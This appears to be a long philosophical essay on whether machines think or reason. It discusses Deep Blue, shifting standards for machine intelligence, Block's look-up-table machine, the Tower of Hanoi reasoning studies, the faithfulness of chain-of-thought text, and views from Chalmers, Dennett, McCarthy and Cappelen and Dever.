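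In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist McDermott (1997) agreed that Deep Blue wasn't really intelligent, but rejected the critics' usual reason, that it only searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must explain it in terms of smaller operations that are not themselves intelligent, such as, presumably, those of a single neuron. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes largely from comparing the board with 10,000 positions she has studied. She isn't aware of doing this, so the right position seems to "just occur" to her and we call her insightful. If a computer made the same comparisons, we would see how laborious they were and call it blind.

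McDermott's argument shows that critics need to explain why Deep Blue's method isn't thinking. Saying that each step is mechanical isn't enough. The argument doesn't show that Deep Blue did think, and McDermott himself objected that the machine was too narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won, so he called it "a little bit" intelligent at most.

Hofstadter and McDermott both compared Deep Blue to an aeroplane but drew opposite conclusions. Hofstadter said that a machine can play chess without deep thought, just as it can fly without flapping its wings. McDermott said that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Their disagreement, which no chess result could settle, is over whether thinking is one way of getting a result, like flapping, or something that people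 and machines can do by different methods, like flying.

### Conversation

Turing built his imitation game around the ability his critics had demanded of machines, which was to learn and use language. Machines can now pass his test, and Gonçalves asks who would have said before then that this takes no intelligence.

Some people said before machines could hold a conversation that conversation would not be enough to show real thinking. Mays wrote in 1952 that even a parrot able to hold a conversation and defend its opinions would not easily convince us that it was consciously thinking. A person who agreed with Mays then and denies that chatbots really think now hasn't moved the standard.

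The New Atlantis published its essay in 2006, when no program could hold a sustained conversation. The essay argues that the characteristic sign of thinking is giving responsive answers that don't just rehash the questioner's words, and that no computer had come anywhere near this. Language models now do it routinely. People learn nearly all their words from other people, so a critic who calls a model's words unoriginal because it learned them from its training text would have to say the same of people. Critics have raised the standard if they once objected only to programs like ELIZA, which handed users' own words back to them, and now object to any machine that has learned from text.

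The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* gives critics of machine thinking a reply that doesn't need to change with each new feat. Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine could do whatever we know how to order it to perform, and the essay stresses that this includes *everything* we know how to order. Each new feat therefore shows that people have made progress in working out what instructions to give, and critics can consistently go on denying that the machine thinks.

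This describes Deep Blue fairly well. It fits language models less well, because their developers did not know how to write instructions for holding a conversation. They wrote instructions for learning from examples, and the model learned to converse from those. The essay's defenders could reply that the developers knew how to make the machine learn, but a teacher may also know how to get a child to learn algebra, and the child still does the thinking when solving an equation.

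### Mathematics

In 1947 Turing predicted that mathematicians would resist machines that could do their work. They would surround that work with mystery, he said, and make excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made dangerous suggestions.

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas made a serious argument that machines could not match human mathematicians. Gödel's theorem implies that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove some arithmetical truths. Lucas argued that a person can see that such a statement is true, although a machine restricted to the system cannot prove it, so minds are not machines. Turing had already considered this kind of argument in 1950 and replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits.

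Computers have contributed to proofs since the four-colour theorem in 1976, and McDermott mentions a new theorem that a computer at Argonne National Laboratory proved in 1996. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found the proof with the company's language model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) records that Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

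This doesn't refute Lucas's argument, because he never denied that a machine could produce proofs within a formal system. People who believed that nothing could settle such a problem without thinking do have to explain the result. They could say that Claude thought, that Alpöge did all the thinking, or that the problem didn't require thinking after all.

It would be hard to give Alpöge all the credit. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". It would also be harder to say that the problem required no thought than it was with chess. Deep Blue's critics could describe its method, and the description made it sound thoughtless. Claude is a language model, so nobody wrote the rules by which it finds proofs. People can say that it predicts text, but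 knowing this would not have let anyone predict the proof. If Turing was right in 1948, people should be slower to deny that a machine like this thinks, though it is too early to know whether they will be.

### What people call essential to being human

In 1951 Turing said it was customary to comfort people by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate, and that he could offer no such comfort. The writer L. M. Sacasas, whom Walbert (2026) quotes, calls this habit a "human of the gaps". Some believers used God to explain whatever science had not yet explained, so they had less to attribute to God as science advanced. Similarly, people who define humanity by what machines can't yet do have less to define it by as machines improve.

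Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether news about AI encourages this habit (described in Simmons 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). They had noticed that when people discussed the victories of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, the conversation turned to what AI still couldn't do. They listed 20 human attributes. Ten were shared with AI, such as using logic, using language and doing computations. The other ten seemed distinctive of humans, such as holding beliefs, having a personality and feeling love. In a survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but by much more on the distinctive ones.

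The researchers then had about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Afterwards, everyone rated how essential each attribute is to being human, and those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. In another experiment, merely telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. Neither Simmons nor Santoro and Monin's own summary gives the size of the effect. The four experiments that measured it had nearly 5,000 participants in total, enough to detect quite a small effect.

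Santoro and Monin had also expected people who read about AI to play down the attributes that humans share with it. Instead, these people rated logic and language just as essential to being human as other participants did. This counts against the simplest version of the AI effect, in which people stop valuing whatever machines can do. It is more consistent with people adding requirements. But participants rated what is essential to being human, not what is essential to thinking, and someone can believe that love is essential to being human without believing that checking a proof requires it.

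The effect may also depend on what the AI is like. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports experiments in which people who met AI with social and emotional abilities saw its mind as more humanlike, and then judged actual people to be less human. When the AI also had abilities that no human has, people contrasted it with humans instead, and the dehumanizing effect was weaker. So meeting AI doesn't always raise people's view of what is special about humans.

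Santoro and Monin ran their experiments before ChatGPT became widely known. They wonder whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened by them.

### Soeffner's reversed Turing test

Some philosophers defend changing the standard. AI researchers joke that real intelligence is whatever AI can't do yet, and Soeffner (2023), in *Meaning–thinking–AI*, takes the joke seriously. Soeffner proposes a "Reverse Turing Test", which uses machines to test theories of thinking:

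1. A theory says that doing a certain thing is enough for thinking.
2. A machine does that thing.
3. The machine still doesn't think.
4. Therefore the theory is wrong, or at least incomplete.

He argues that many theories of thinking fail because they would count too many machines as thinking. If thinking were manipulating symbols, ordinary computers would think. If it were forming mental representations, image generators would too, and if it were reflecting on one's own operations, so would any program with a suitable feedback loop.

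The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the third step. Someone who accepts one of these theories can conclude at the second step that the machine thinks, as Simon did with Deep Blue. Soeffner rejects this because he believes that thinking is an experience and that machines have no experiences. Without that belief, his test would not eliminate any theories.

The theories that survive make thinking depend on what Soeffner calls *Sinn*, a German word that covers meaning, the senses, the mind, desire, direction and purpose. For him, thinking is organising and articulating *Sinn*. He says many animals experience some of it but reorganise it much less than humans do, while software reorganises symbols without experiencing anything. His example is a self-driving car, which doesn't change its driving style to suit the music. But a careful human driver may not either, and nobody concludes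 that she isn't thinking.

Soeffner believes that when machines outperform people at nearly everything, it would be as mistaken to say that they don't think or know anything as to say that they do. Until someone finds a better word, he calls what machines do "not-not-thinking".

### Telling a discovery from an excuse

Changing a standard can be the right response to new information. Suppose a teacher sets an exam to test whether pupils understand history, and discovers that some passed by memorising answers from an old paper. She is right to change the exam, because it didn't test understanding. But if she changed it only for pupils she disliked, or changed it again whenever one of them passed, we would suspect she had already decided to fail them.

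We can ask the same questions about a standard for thinking. Did anyone state it before a machine met it? Do people have to meet it too?

| Standard | Stated before a machine met it? | Do people have to meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery of language (Jefferson and Polanyi, 1949) | Yes, by many decades. | No. Someone who has lost the power of speech may still think. |
| Music or literature of artistic quality (Hofstadter, 1996) | Yes, but only after he had given up on chess. | No. Most people never produce any. |
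| Breadth (McDermott, 1997) | Yes. Language models now have much of it. | Largely. Almost everyone can deal with a wide variety of situations. |
| Responsive and original conversation (The New Atlantis, 2006) | Yes. | No. The essay says that we accept any human being as a thinker on sight. |
| Experience (Searle; Soeffner) | Yes. Jefferson was already demanding felt emotions in 1949. | Perhaps not, since people seem to solve some problems unconsciously. |

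Breadth does best on both counts. If someone who demanded breadth in 1997 now said that it had never mattered, that would be good evidence of an excuse, but the same claim from a different person would not be. McCorduck's "chorus of critics" had many members, and a group can seem to change its mind even if none of its members has.

Stating a standard in advance isn't enough if the speaker plans to replace it. After the 1996 match, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked, "what's the new arbitrary measure?", and suggested playing go or filling in a tax form. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord at least gave a reason for preferring a new test. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, he argued that chess can in theory be reduced to mathematical operations and that the true test is creating something, such as a work of fiction. We could check whether supporters of such a standard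 are sincere by asking if they would accept that a machine that met it was thinking, and if not, what else they would want.

It can be reasonable to demand more *evidence* from machines than from people. We know that other people have brains like ours and learned to reason much as we did, so we assume that a stranger can think without testing her. With a machine, we have less evidence apart from its behavior. But this justifies only stricter testing. If a machine passes the stricter tests, critics can't then deny that its reasoning is thinking by pointing to a fault they would overlook in a person.

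Experiments on art show how to look for such a double standard. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* reports an experiment in which 709 Americans each judged two paintings. Participants rated the first painting as less creative and less valuable if it was labelled AI-made than if it was labelled human-made. They also rated a painting labelled human-made as more creative if they had just seen one labelled AI-made. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) cites many studies in which people were poor at telling AI's creative work from that of humans, but liked a work less once they suspected or learned that AI had made it.

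This isn't necessarily prejudice, because how someone made a painting may be part of what people mean by calling it creative. Creativity also isn't the same as thinking, but researchers could use the same method to study judgments of understanding. They could give people identical proofs or legal opinions, labeled as human or machine work, and ask whether the author understood the subject. If people said that only the human author did, researchers could ask why. Some might answer that the machine could have copied the argument, which would be a request for more evidence. If they still denied that it understood after learning that nobody had made the argument before, they would need another reason.

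Many would probably say that the machine experiences nothing. Critics have used that standard since 1949, and they have no need to move it because no feat of calculation, chess or mathematics can meet it. But they also have to apply it to people. A mathematician may go to bed stuck on a problem and wake up with the solution. If thinking has to be an experience, then whatever worked out the solution while she slept wasn't thinking, even if it did the hardest part of the proof. Soeffner could accept this and say that she began to think only when the solution occurred to her. Anyone who would rather say that she solved it by thinking unconsciously in her sleep needs a different reason to deny that a machine thinks.

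## Real and apparent reasoning inside machines

Someone who accepts that machines can reason may still doubt that a machine reasoned its way to a particular answer. A language model that gives 408 as the product of 17 and 24 may have calculated it or remembered it. Both processes can happen in a machine, so this distinction between real and apparent reasoning would still hold even if everyone stopped objecting that machines only simulate thinking.

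### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block worked out in detail what Shannon and McCarthy's look-up table would show. English has a finite number of words, so there are only finitely many conversations that two people could type in an hour. Suppose a team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its next sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

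Block describes a machine that would reply sensibly to anything, but he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it.

On Block's view, a machine could be intelligent without thinking as people do. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work very differently from ours. He says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument rules out only one of the many ways a machine might produce conversation.

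Nobody could build the machine, because by Block's estimate its list would contain about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Opponents who said that intelligence means replying sensibly *without* such an enormous list would be accepting his conclusion, because they would be setting a condition on what happens inside the machine.

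Block also considers the objection that he is giving "intelligent" a new meaning. In reply, he describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. People would take him for a genius until they found out how he did it. They would then change their opinion of the man but not their concept of intelligence, which already allowed for misleading performances. The same seems true of someone who stops calling the machine intelligent after learning about the list.

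*Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that Block's machine isn't intelligent, but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this. This argument requires a flaw in what the machine says, although Block stipulated that all its replies are sensible.

It is harder to say which inner processes are intelligent. Block says his machine lacks a certain "richness", which may have to do with general principles of learning and problem-solving, but admits he can't say much more. He describes another computer that works out what you will type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. He thinks the computer isn't doing philosophy even when you are. Chalmers's criterion suggests that it is, as long as the calculation reproduces your brain's organisation. So people can agree that the process matters but disagree about which processes count as reasoning.

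No language model could store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. But Block mentions a more practical machine, with a smaller stock of prepared conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's. He suggests it might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. Sceptics often suspect that language models work in a similar way, memorising a great deal and covering the rest with shortcuts.

### "Reasoning" as the name of a kind of text

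Before answering, a reasoning model writes text called a "chain of thought" or "reasoning trace". This text looks like evidence that the model is really reasoning, because it often reads like someone working through a problem. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train models to write it. The model receives a problem and writes intermediate text followed by an answer. A program checks the answer, and the training makes the model more likely to write sequences that end in correct answers. Typically, nothing checks whether the intermediate text makes sense.

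"Reasoning" has therefore become a technical word for this text, or for the practice of writing it. The word is ambiguous in the same way as "proof", and a model can produce reasoning in the sense of text without having reasoned.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that the ambiguity of words like "reasoning" and "thinking" is useful to the people who build and sell the models. One of their examples is the paper that popularised the phrase "chain of thought". In the text, Jason Wei and colleagues leave open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", but in the title they write that the method "Elicits Reasoning". Some newer models have a setting called "enable thinking", which makes them write longer responses. The public and investors hear the everyday meaning of such words, while experts who are challenged can say they meant only the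 technical one. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". They don't claim it has to be intentional, only that the misunderstanding is foreseeable and that universities, companies and newspapers reward the language that causes it.

They are right about the title of Wei's paper. It is less clear how much such language misleads people, since Hou and colleagues found that human-sounding wording had little or no effect on readers in a single session.

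LaCroix and colleagues also offer a table of literal substitutes, some of which are no more neutral than the words they replace. They translate "reasoning" as "multi-step pattern completion over learned representations", which suggests that nothing more is going on. Under "introspection", they write that a model does not access its own internal states. A glossary can't settle that claim, because it is about how models work and conflicts with some of the research they cite.

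In 1976, McDermott advised programmers not to label part of a program UNDERSTAND. They should call it something like G0034, and then see whether they can convince anyone that it carries out some part of understanding. This leaves open whether the program understands anything. We can do the same with the text that a reasoning model writes, by giving it a meaningless name and asking what evidence there is that it is reasoning.

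### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), an influential attempt to find out whether language models reason or only appear to. They gave models four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder by adding pieces. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

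Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly. On easy puzzles, the direct-answer models did as well or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, and on the hardest ones both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models at first wrote more before answering, but near the point where they began to fail they wrote less, although they had room to write more. Telling them how to solve the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. One model made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk version, but couldn't solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The researchers suggest that its training text contained few larger River Crossing puzzles.

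Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen points out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, so the test had marked models down for not solving puzzles that had no solution. Lawsen also quotes a model that stopped listing moves in the Tower of Hanoi "to avoid making this too long". When asked for a program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

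In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the longest Tower of Hanoi ones. They answered that models mostly failed at River Crossing with three or more pairs, and that in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi the first wrong move came around move 40, long before a model could have run out of space for its answer. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) supports them on space, since no model in its tests with up to eight disks had its answer cut off.

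In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing tests with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model began to fail at about eight disks, even when they asked for only a few moves at a time. But it easily solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. So Lawsen was right that part of the original test was unfair, but limited output space does not fully explain the failures in the Tower of Hanoi.

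A steady rate of small slips can look like a sudden collapse, so a collapse doesn't show that a model has stopped reasoning. A model with a 99% chance of getting each move right would finish the five-disk puzzle about 73% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle about 8% of the time, and the ten-disk puzzle about once in 30,000 attempts. But slips wouldn't explain why the models wrote less when the puzzles got harder, so they may not be the only cause.

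Three papers from 2026 try to separate these possibilities. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* distinguishes the difficulty of choosing among many possible steps from errors that build up even when there is no choice to make. *LEAD* gives the model the best strategy and asks for the position after each move, so researchers can tell whether the model picked the wrong move or lost track of the disks. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* extends the approach to nine puzzles and again describes a sharp collapse when a solution becomes too long for a model to track.

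By November 2025, a system built from language models had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making more than a million moves without a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that this worked because the system's designers had split the task into small parts. Without that split, a language model may lose track of the moves, but a person who tried to make 255 moves in her head probably would too, and nobody would conclude that she couldn't reason.

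Shojaee and Lawsen disagree largely about what reasoning is. Lawsen thinks that a model that writes a correct program has understood the puzzle, and that listing thousands of moves is just typing. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a student who uses software in a calculus exam doesn't show that she understands calculus, and they cite the Chinese room as an example of using tools without comprehension. But finding a method and carrying it out are different abilities. The human computers whom Turing described carried out methods that other people had found, and a mathematician may find a method that she is too careless to carry out.

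The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of whether a model can find a method, because the solution is very well known and Shojaee and colleagues think it was probably in the models' training text. Neither a list of moves nor a program therefore shows whether a model can work out something new. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is much better evidence that some models now can. The 2025 scores are from older models, but people still disagree about whether reasoning means finding a method or following one.

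### Do the written steps lead to the answer?

Even if a model works something out, the text it writes may not describe how. Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling this text "thoughts" for that reason. Their main evidence comes from models trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example included the steps a standard search method took to find the path. The models learned to write similar steps, so researchers could check whether those steps were valid and led to their answers. The researchers found only a loose connection between valid steps and correct paths.

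They then trained other models on examples in which the steps belonged to a different maze. These models did as well as the earlier ones, and sometimes better. Accuracy dropped only when the training examples mixed correct steps with swapped ones. Further training that rewarded correct paths made the models more accurate, but the steps they wrote remained mostly invalid. So writing intermediate text can help a model even if the text doesn't describe how to reach the answer.

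The length of the intermediate text can also be misleading, because a longer text doesn't always mean harder thinking. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long texts, and failed, when researchers gave it an open space with no walls. In another experiment, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they also saw the intermediate text or a summary of it.

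The maze experiments used models trained for a single task, so they may not show much about large models that write ordinary sentences. But Kambhampati and colleagues found something similar when they trained general-purpose models to answer questions. Among models trained on right answers, those that learned from wrong steps outperformed those that learned from right steps.

None of this shows that the models didn't reason. A model that finds its way through a new maze has done something to solve it, even if the steps it wrote are nonsense. Kambhampati and colleagues say they are concerned with whether the text leads logically to the answer, not whether it resembles human reasoning. They also mention that people's explanations of their own thinking may reveal little about how they thought. If we learned that a chess player had made up her explanation of a good move afterwards, we would stop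 trusting the explanation, but we wouldn't conclude that she had moved without thinking.

Researchers can also test whether a model uses its written steps by changing them. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) put errors into a model's steps and found that the model could still reach the right answer. The model may have remembered the answer, since the problems came from a public collection. The study therefore used another model to change the numbers, names and settings, and repeated the test on the new problems.

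Even when a model can't have memorized the answer, its success has more than one possible explanation. It may have worked out the answer without using the text, or it may have used the text and corrected the error without writing the correction down. In the second case, the model is arguably reasoning better than the text suggests. To tell which happened, researchers need to look at what the model does internally when it reaches the error.

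### Working out an answer or recalling it

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that researchers should judge the process as well as the answer, because a model can get an answer right without reasoning. In what the paper calls memorisation, a model repeats text it has seen, almost word for word, and usually fails if the question changes much. In what it calls comprehension, the model can handle rewording but still relies on which words tend to go together. Asking a model to name a logical fallacy, for example, mostly tests whether it remembers a definition.

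One way to detect memorisation is to ask for an answer that nobody could work out from the information given. *Reveree* (2026) does this with security puzzles that normally require the solver to take a program apart to find a hidden string of characters. The researchers gave models a description of each puzzle but not the program. Claude Opus 4.7 still produced the complete string for 7.4% of the puzzles in one public collection, which it could hardly have done without remembering them. For 25.9% it got at least four characters in a row, though some of those may have been guesses. On another collection, no model produced a complete string. A good score on the first collection is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than the same score on the second.

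Another way to tell real reasoning from apparent reasoning is to ask a question that looks familiar but has a different answer. A well-known riddle asks how a man without a hat or umbrella can walk through the rain without getting his hair wet, and the answer is that he is bald. If the man has an umbrella, the umbrella keeps his hair dry, but someone who has heard the original may still say that he is bald. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on real riddles and on questions that only looked like riddles. On average, the models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the other questions. The researchers also gave the models the first 40% of each real riddle to continue word for word, and concluded that the models may have retrieved some answers from memory.

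The models still got about half of the look-alikes right. People fall for trick questions too, usually because they answer before thinking the question through. Such a mistake is a good sign that someone didn't reason on that occasion, but they may still be able to.

According to *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), earlier work found that a single pattern in a model's internal activity can separate questions that call for reasoning from questions that call for recalling a fact. This shows that the model treats the two kinds of question differently, but it may not reason about the first kind, just as a pupil may recognise an algebra problem without being able to solve it.

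If these methods improve, researchers will be able to say that a model worked out one answer and remembered another. The distinction won't always be clear, since a student who adapts a remembered method to a new problem does some of each. But because it applies to people as well as machines, it is no reason to say that machines as such only simulate reasoning.

### New words for what machines do

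Some researchers would rather avoid arguing about words like "thinking". Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants to explain AI systems by what they represent as true and what they aim at. We explain people similarly when we say that someone took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Philosophers call beliefs and desires "propositional attitudes" because they are attitudes to a proposition, such as that it will rain. Chalmers thinks we need to know a system's attitudes, not just which topics it represents. If a system represents an earthquake, it matters a great deal whether it believes one has happened or is trying to cause one.

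Beliefs and desires are usually taken to be mental states, so people who deny that machines have minds will also deny that machines have beliefs or desires. Chalmers therefore proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has them, since it can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. His long-term aim is "thought logging", which means recording the most important attitudes in an AI system as they change over time. He doubts that the text that reasoning models write can serve as such a record, because it often misstates the reasons for an answer and leaves much out.

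This is conceptual engineering, and it should work for many purposes. An engineer can ask whether a system is aiming at something dangerous without first deciding whether it has a mind. But because the new term also covers thermostats, it can't be used to explain what a person has that a thermostat lacks. Chalmers treats that as a separate project. He thinks there are several notions of belief, which he calls "belief1, belief2, and so on", and that arguments about which of them is really *belief* are at least partly about words. He adds that people can still have a real dispute about which systems have each one.

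In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) want new words for another reason. They believe machines and people divide up the world differently, and familiar words hide the difference. In 2017, for example, researchers found a unit in a neural network that responded to whether text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would label its concept *sentiment* with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it may differ from the human one in ways nobody has discovered.

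Such words could also help people learn from machines. Hewitt and colleagues describe a study in which researchers found chess concepts in the program AlphaZero that people didn't have, and taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which they trained new words that a language model could understand in ordinary instructions, including one for what the model itself treats as a good response.

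They consider the objection that we don't need new words because we can describe any new concept with a longer phrase. They reply that people would struggle to communicate if they had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. This is a good reason to invent words, but it suggests that the new words would mostly save time. If grandmasters can learn AlphaZero's concepts, humans can understand at least some machine concepts.

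We could treat "reasoning" the same way, with one word for what people do and another for what language models do. People would then be less likely to assume that the two are the same because they share a name, and the new words wouldn't suggest that they are different, as LaCroix and colleagues' substitutes do. But we still wouldn't know whether they *are* different. Gonçalves's names for human and machine thinking, think-1 and think-2, don't settle this either. Block imagines a similar objection, in which creatures unlike us have "shmintelligence" and ask why intelligence should be any better. He answers that he has nothing against different kinds of mind, and that his machine fails because of what it lacks.

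Splitting the word therefore removes some of the disagreement, but mostly it divides the old question into separate ones. If Lawsen and Shojaee used different words for finding a method and following one, they could agree that the models of 2025 could write the program but often failed to carry out the moves. They would still disagree about why the models failed, and experiments could help to settle that.

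Suppose a tenant asks a model whether her lease allows her to keep a dog, and then asks whether it really reasoned about the lease. She may want to know whether it copied its answer from a discussion of some other lease, which researchers can test by changing the lease's terms. She may want to know whether its explanation was the actual reason for its answer, which is harder to test. Or she may want to know whether it understood the lease. Searle and his critics disagree about that question, and calling what the model does "understanding-M" would not settle it.

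## Reasons for and against extending the concept to machines

By Jackman's test, English speakers could probably apply "thinking" to machines that reason about almost anything, or reserve it for beings that have experiences, without changing what the word means. So people can ask which usage they should adopt. Putnam would have included robots like Oscar because he thought it silly to discriminate by the hardness of their parts. Others have given more practical reasons for and against extending the concept to machines.

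### Predicting machines by their beliefs and goals

In "Intentional Systems" (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. The first is to calculate what its circuits will do, and the second is to read its program and assume that it runs as designed. The third, which is usually easier, is to assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and so will choose the best move. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He thought it was already a player's best hope against a good program, because even the designers could no longer predict such programs from their design.

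In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) calls it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He calls it useful if it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine.

John McCarthy's house once got too hot upstairs. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. In fact, a controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Each explanation points to a different part to check.

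Describing a machine as having beliefs can be useful even to someone who has its complete program. McCarthy points out that the machine's current state may be impossible to observe directly, and that simulating the machine might take a billion times too long. When a shared computer won't run somebody's program, a technician can ask whether the system believes that this user has just had a turn, or that he has used up his quota. She can often test these possibilities while knowing little about the code.

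One objection is that this ascribes beliefs too readily, since even a thermostat has them. McCarthy admits that he chose thermostats partly to provoke people, but he ascribes mental qualities one at a time. His thermostat can believe only that the room is too hot, too cold or OK. It doesn't reason, and there is no need to say that it understands the concept of being too cold. People can therefore ascribe three beliefs to it without saying that it thinks.

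A more serious objection is that a description can be useful without being true. People could predict the replies of Block's machine by asking what Aunt Bertha believes, even though the machine only looks up sentences. McCarthy partly answers this, because he wants the beliefs we ascribe to a machine to fit its internal changes as well as its behaviour.

His test of legitimacy is also more demanding than it looks. If a colleague understands a contract, we expect her to notice when someone changes an important clause. If a model is said to understand the contract but doesn't notice, we can't infer the same things from the word "understands" as we do when we apply it to her. The test therefore supports extending some mental verbs to some machines, and the answer for any one verb could change as machines change.

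### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, which knows, believes and wants things, makes plans and acts on them. Their defence is unusually broad, since most people in this debate concentrate on one mental capacity or class of mental states, as *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) observes. If Cappelen and Dever are right, "understands" already applies to ChatGPT and people who withhold the word are mistaken about ChatGPT, so theirs isn't quite an argument for extending a concept.

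One argument for extending the concept to machines starts from the everyday observation that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and answers correctly. Its proponents then add connections between mental states. Anything that reliably answers questions about a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows something also believes it. Answering is an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has most of a mind. They deliberately leave out consciousness, partly because they doubt that the word refers to a single thing.

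Some people who would extend the concept to machines aren't worried by the Chinese room, because they treat conversation as evidence of understanding, not as what understanding consists of. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. Likewise, the thought experiment shows at most that evidence of understanding can mislead us. This is a fair reply to anyone who relies on the thought experiment alone. But our confidence about Jones should depend on how often innocent people end up standing over corpses with knives, and we don't know how often machines converse well without understanding anything.

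Cappelen and Dever argue that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind. They put the success rate at well over 99%, since hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for an object. Until recently, though, nothing without a mind could keep up a long conversation. A cashier who has never accepted a forged banknote has shown little skill if nobody has ever handed her a good forgery. Language models are trained on human writing, so they produce the signs that people normally rely on, whether or not they have minds. Cappelen and Dever reply that we don't seem to rely on things looking human, because we readily attribute minds to very strange creatures in fiction. But our willingness to attribute minds to strange things doesn't show that we would be right to.

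The connections between mental states raise a similar problem. Cappelen and Dever imagine a man called Adam, who agrees that Claude has told him the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows it. They accuse him of special pleading, because he would infer knowledge from a person's answer. However, an inference that has always been safe can fail when a technology produces new cases. For example, refusing to infer from a surrogate mother's pregnancy that she produced the ovum isn't special pleading if the ovum is known to have come from another woman. The accusation against Adam is fair unless he can provide a similar fact about how Claude produces its answers.

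*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are. Those disagreements are unlikely to end soon, and in the meantime people need a way to talk about what the machines do.

### What mental verbs can hide

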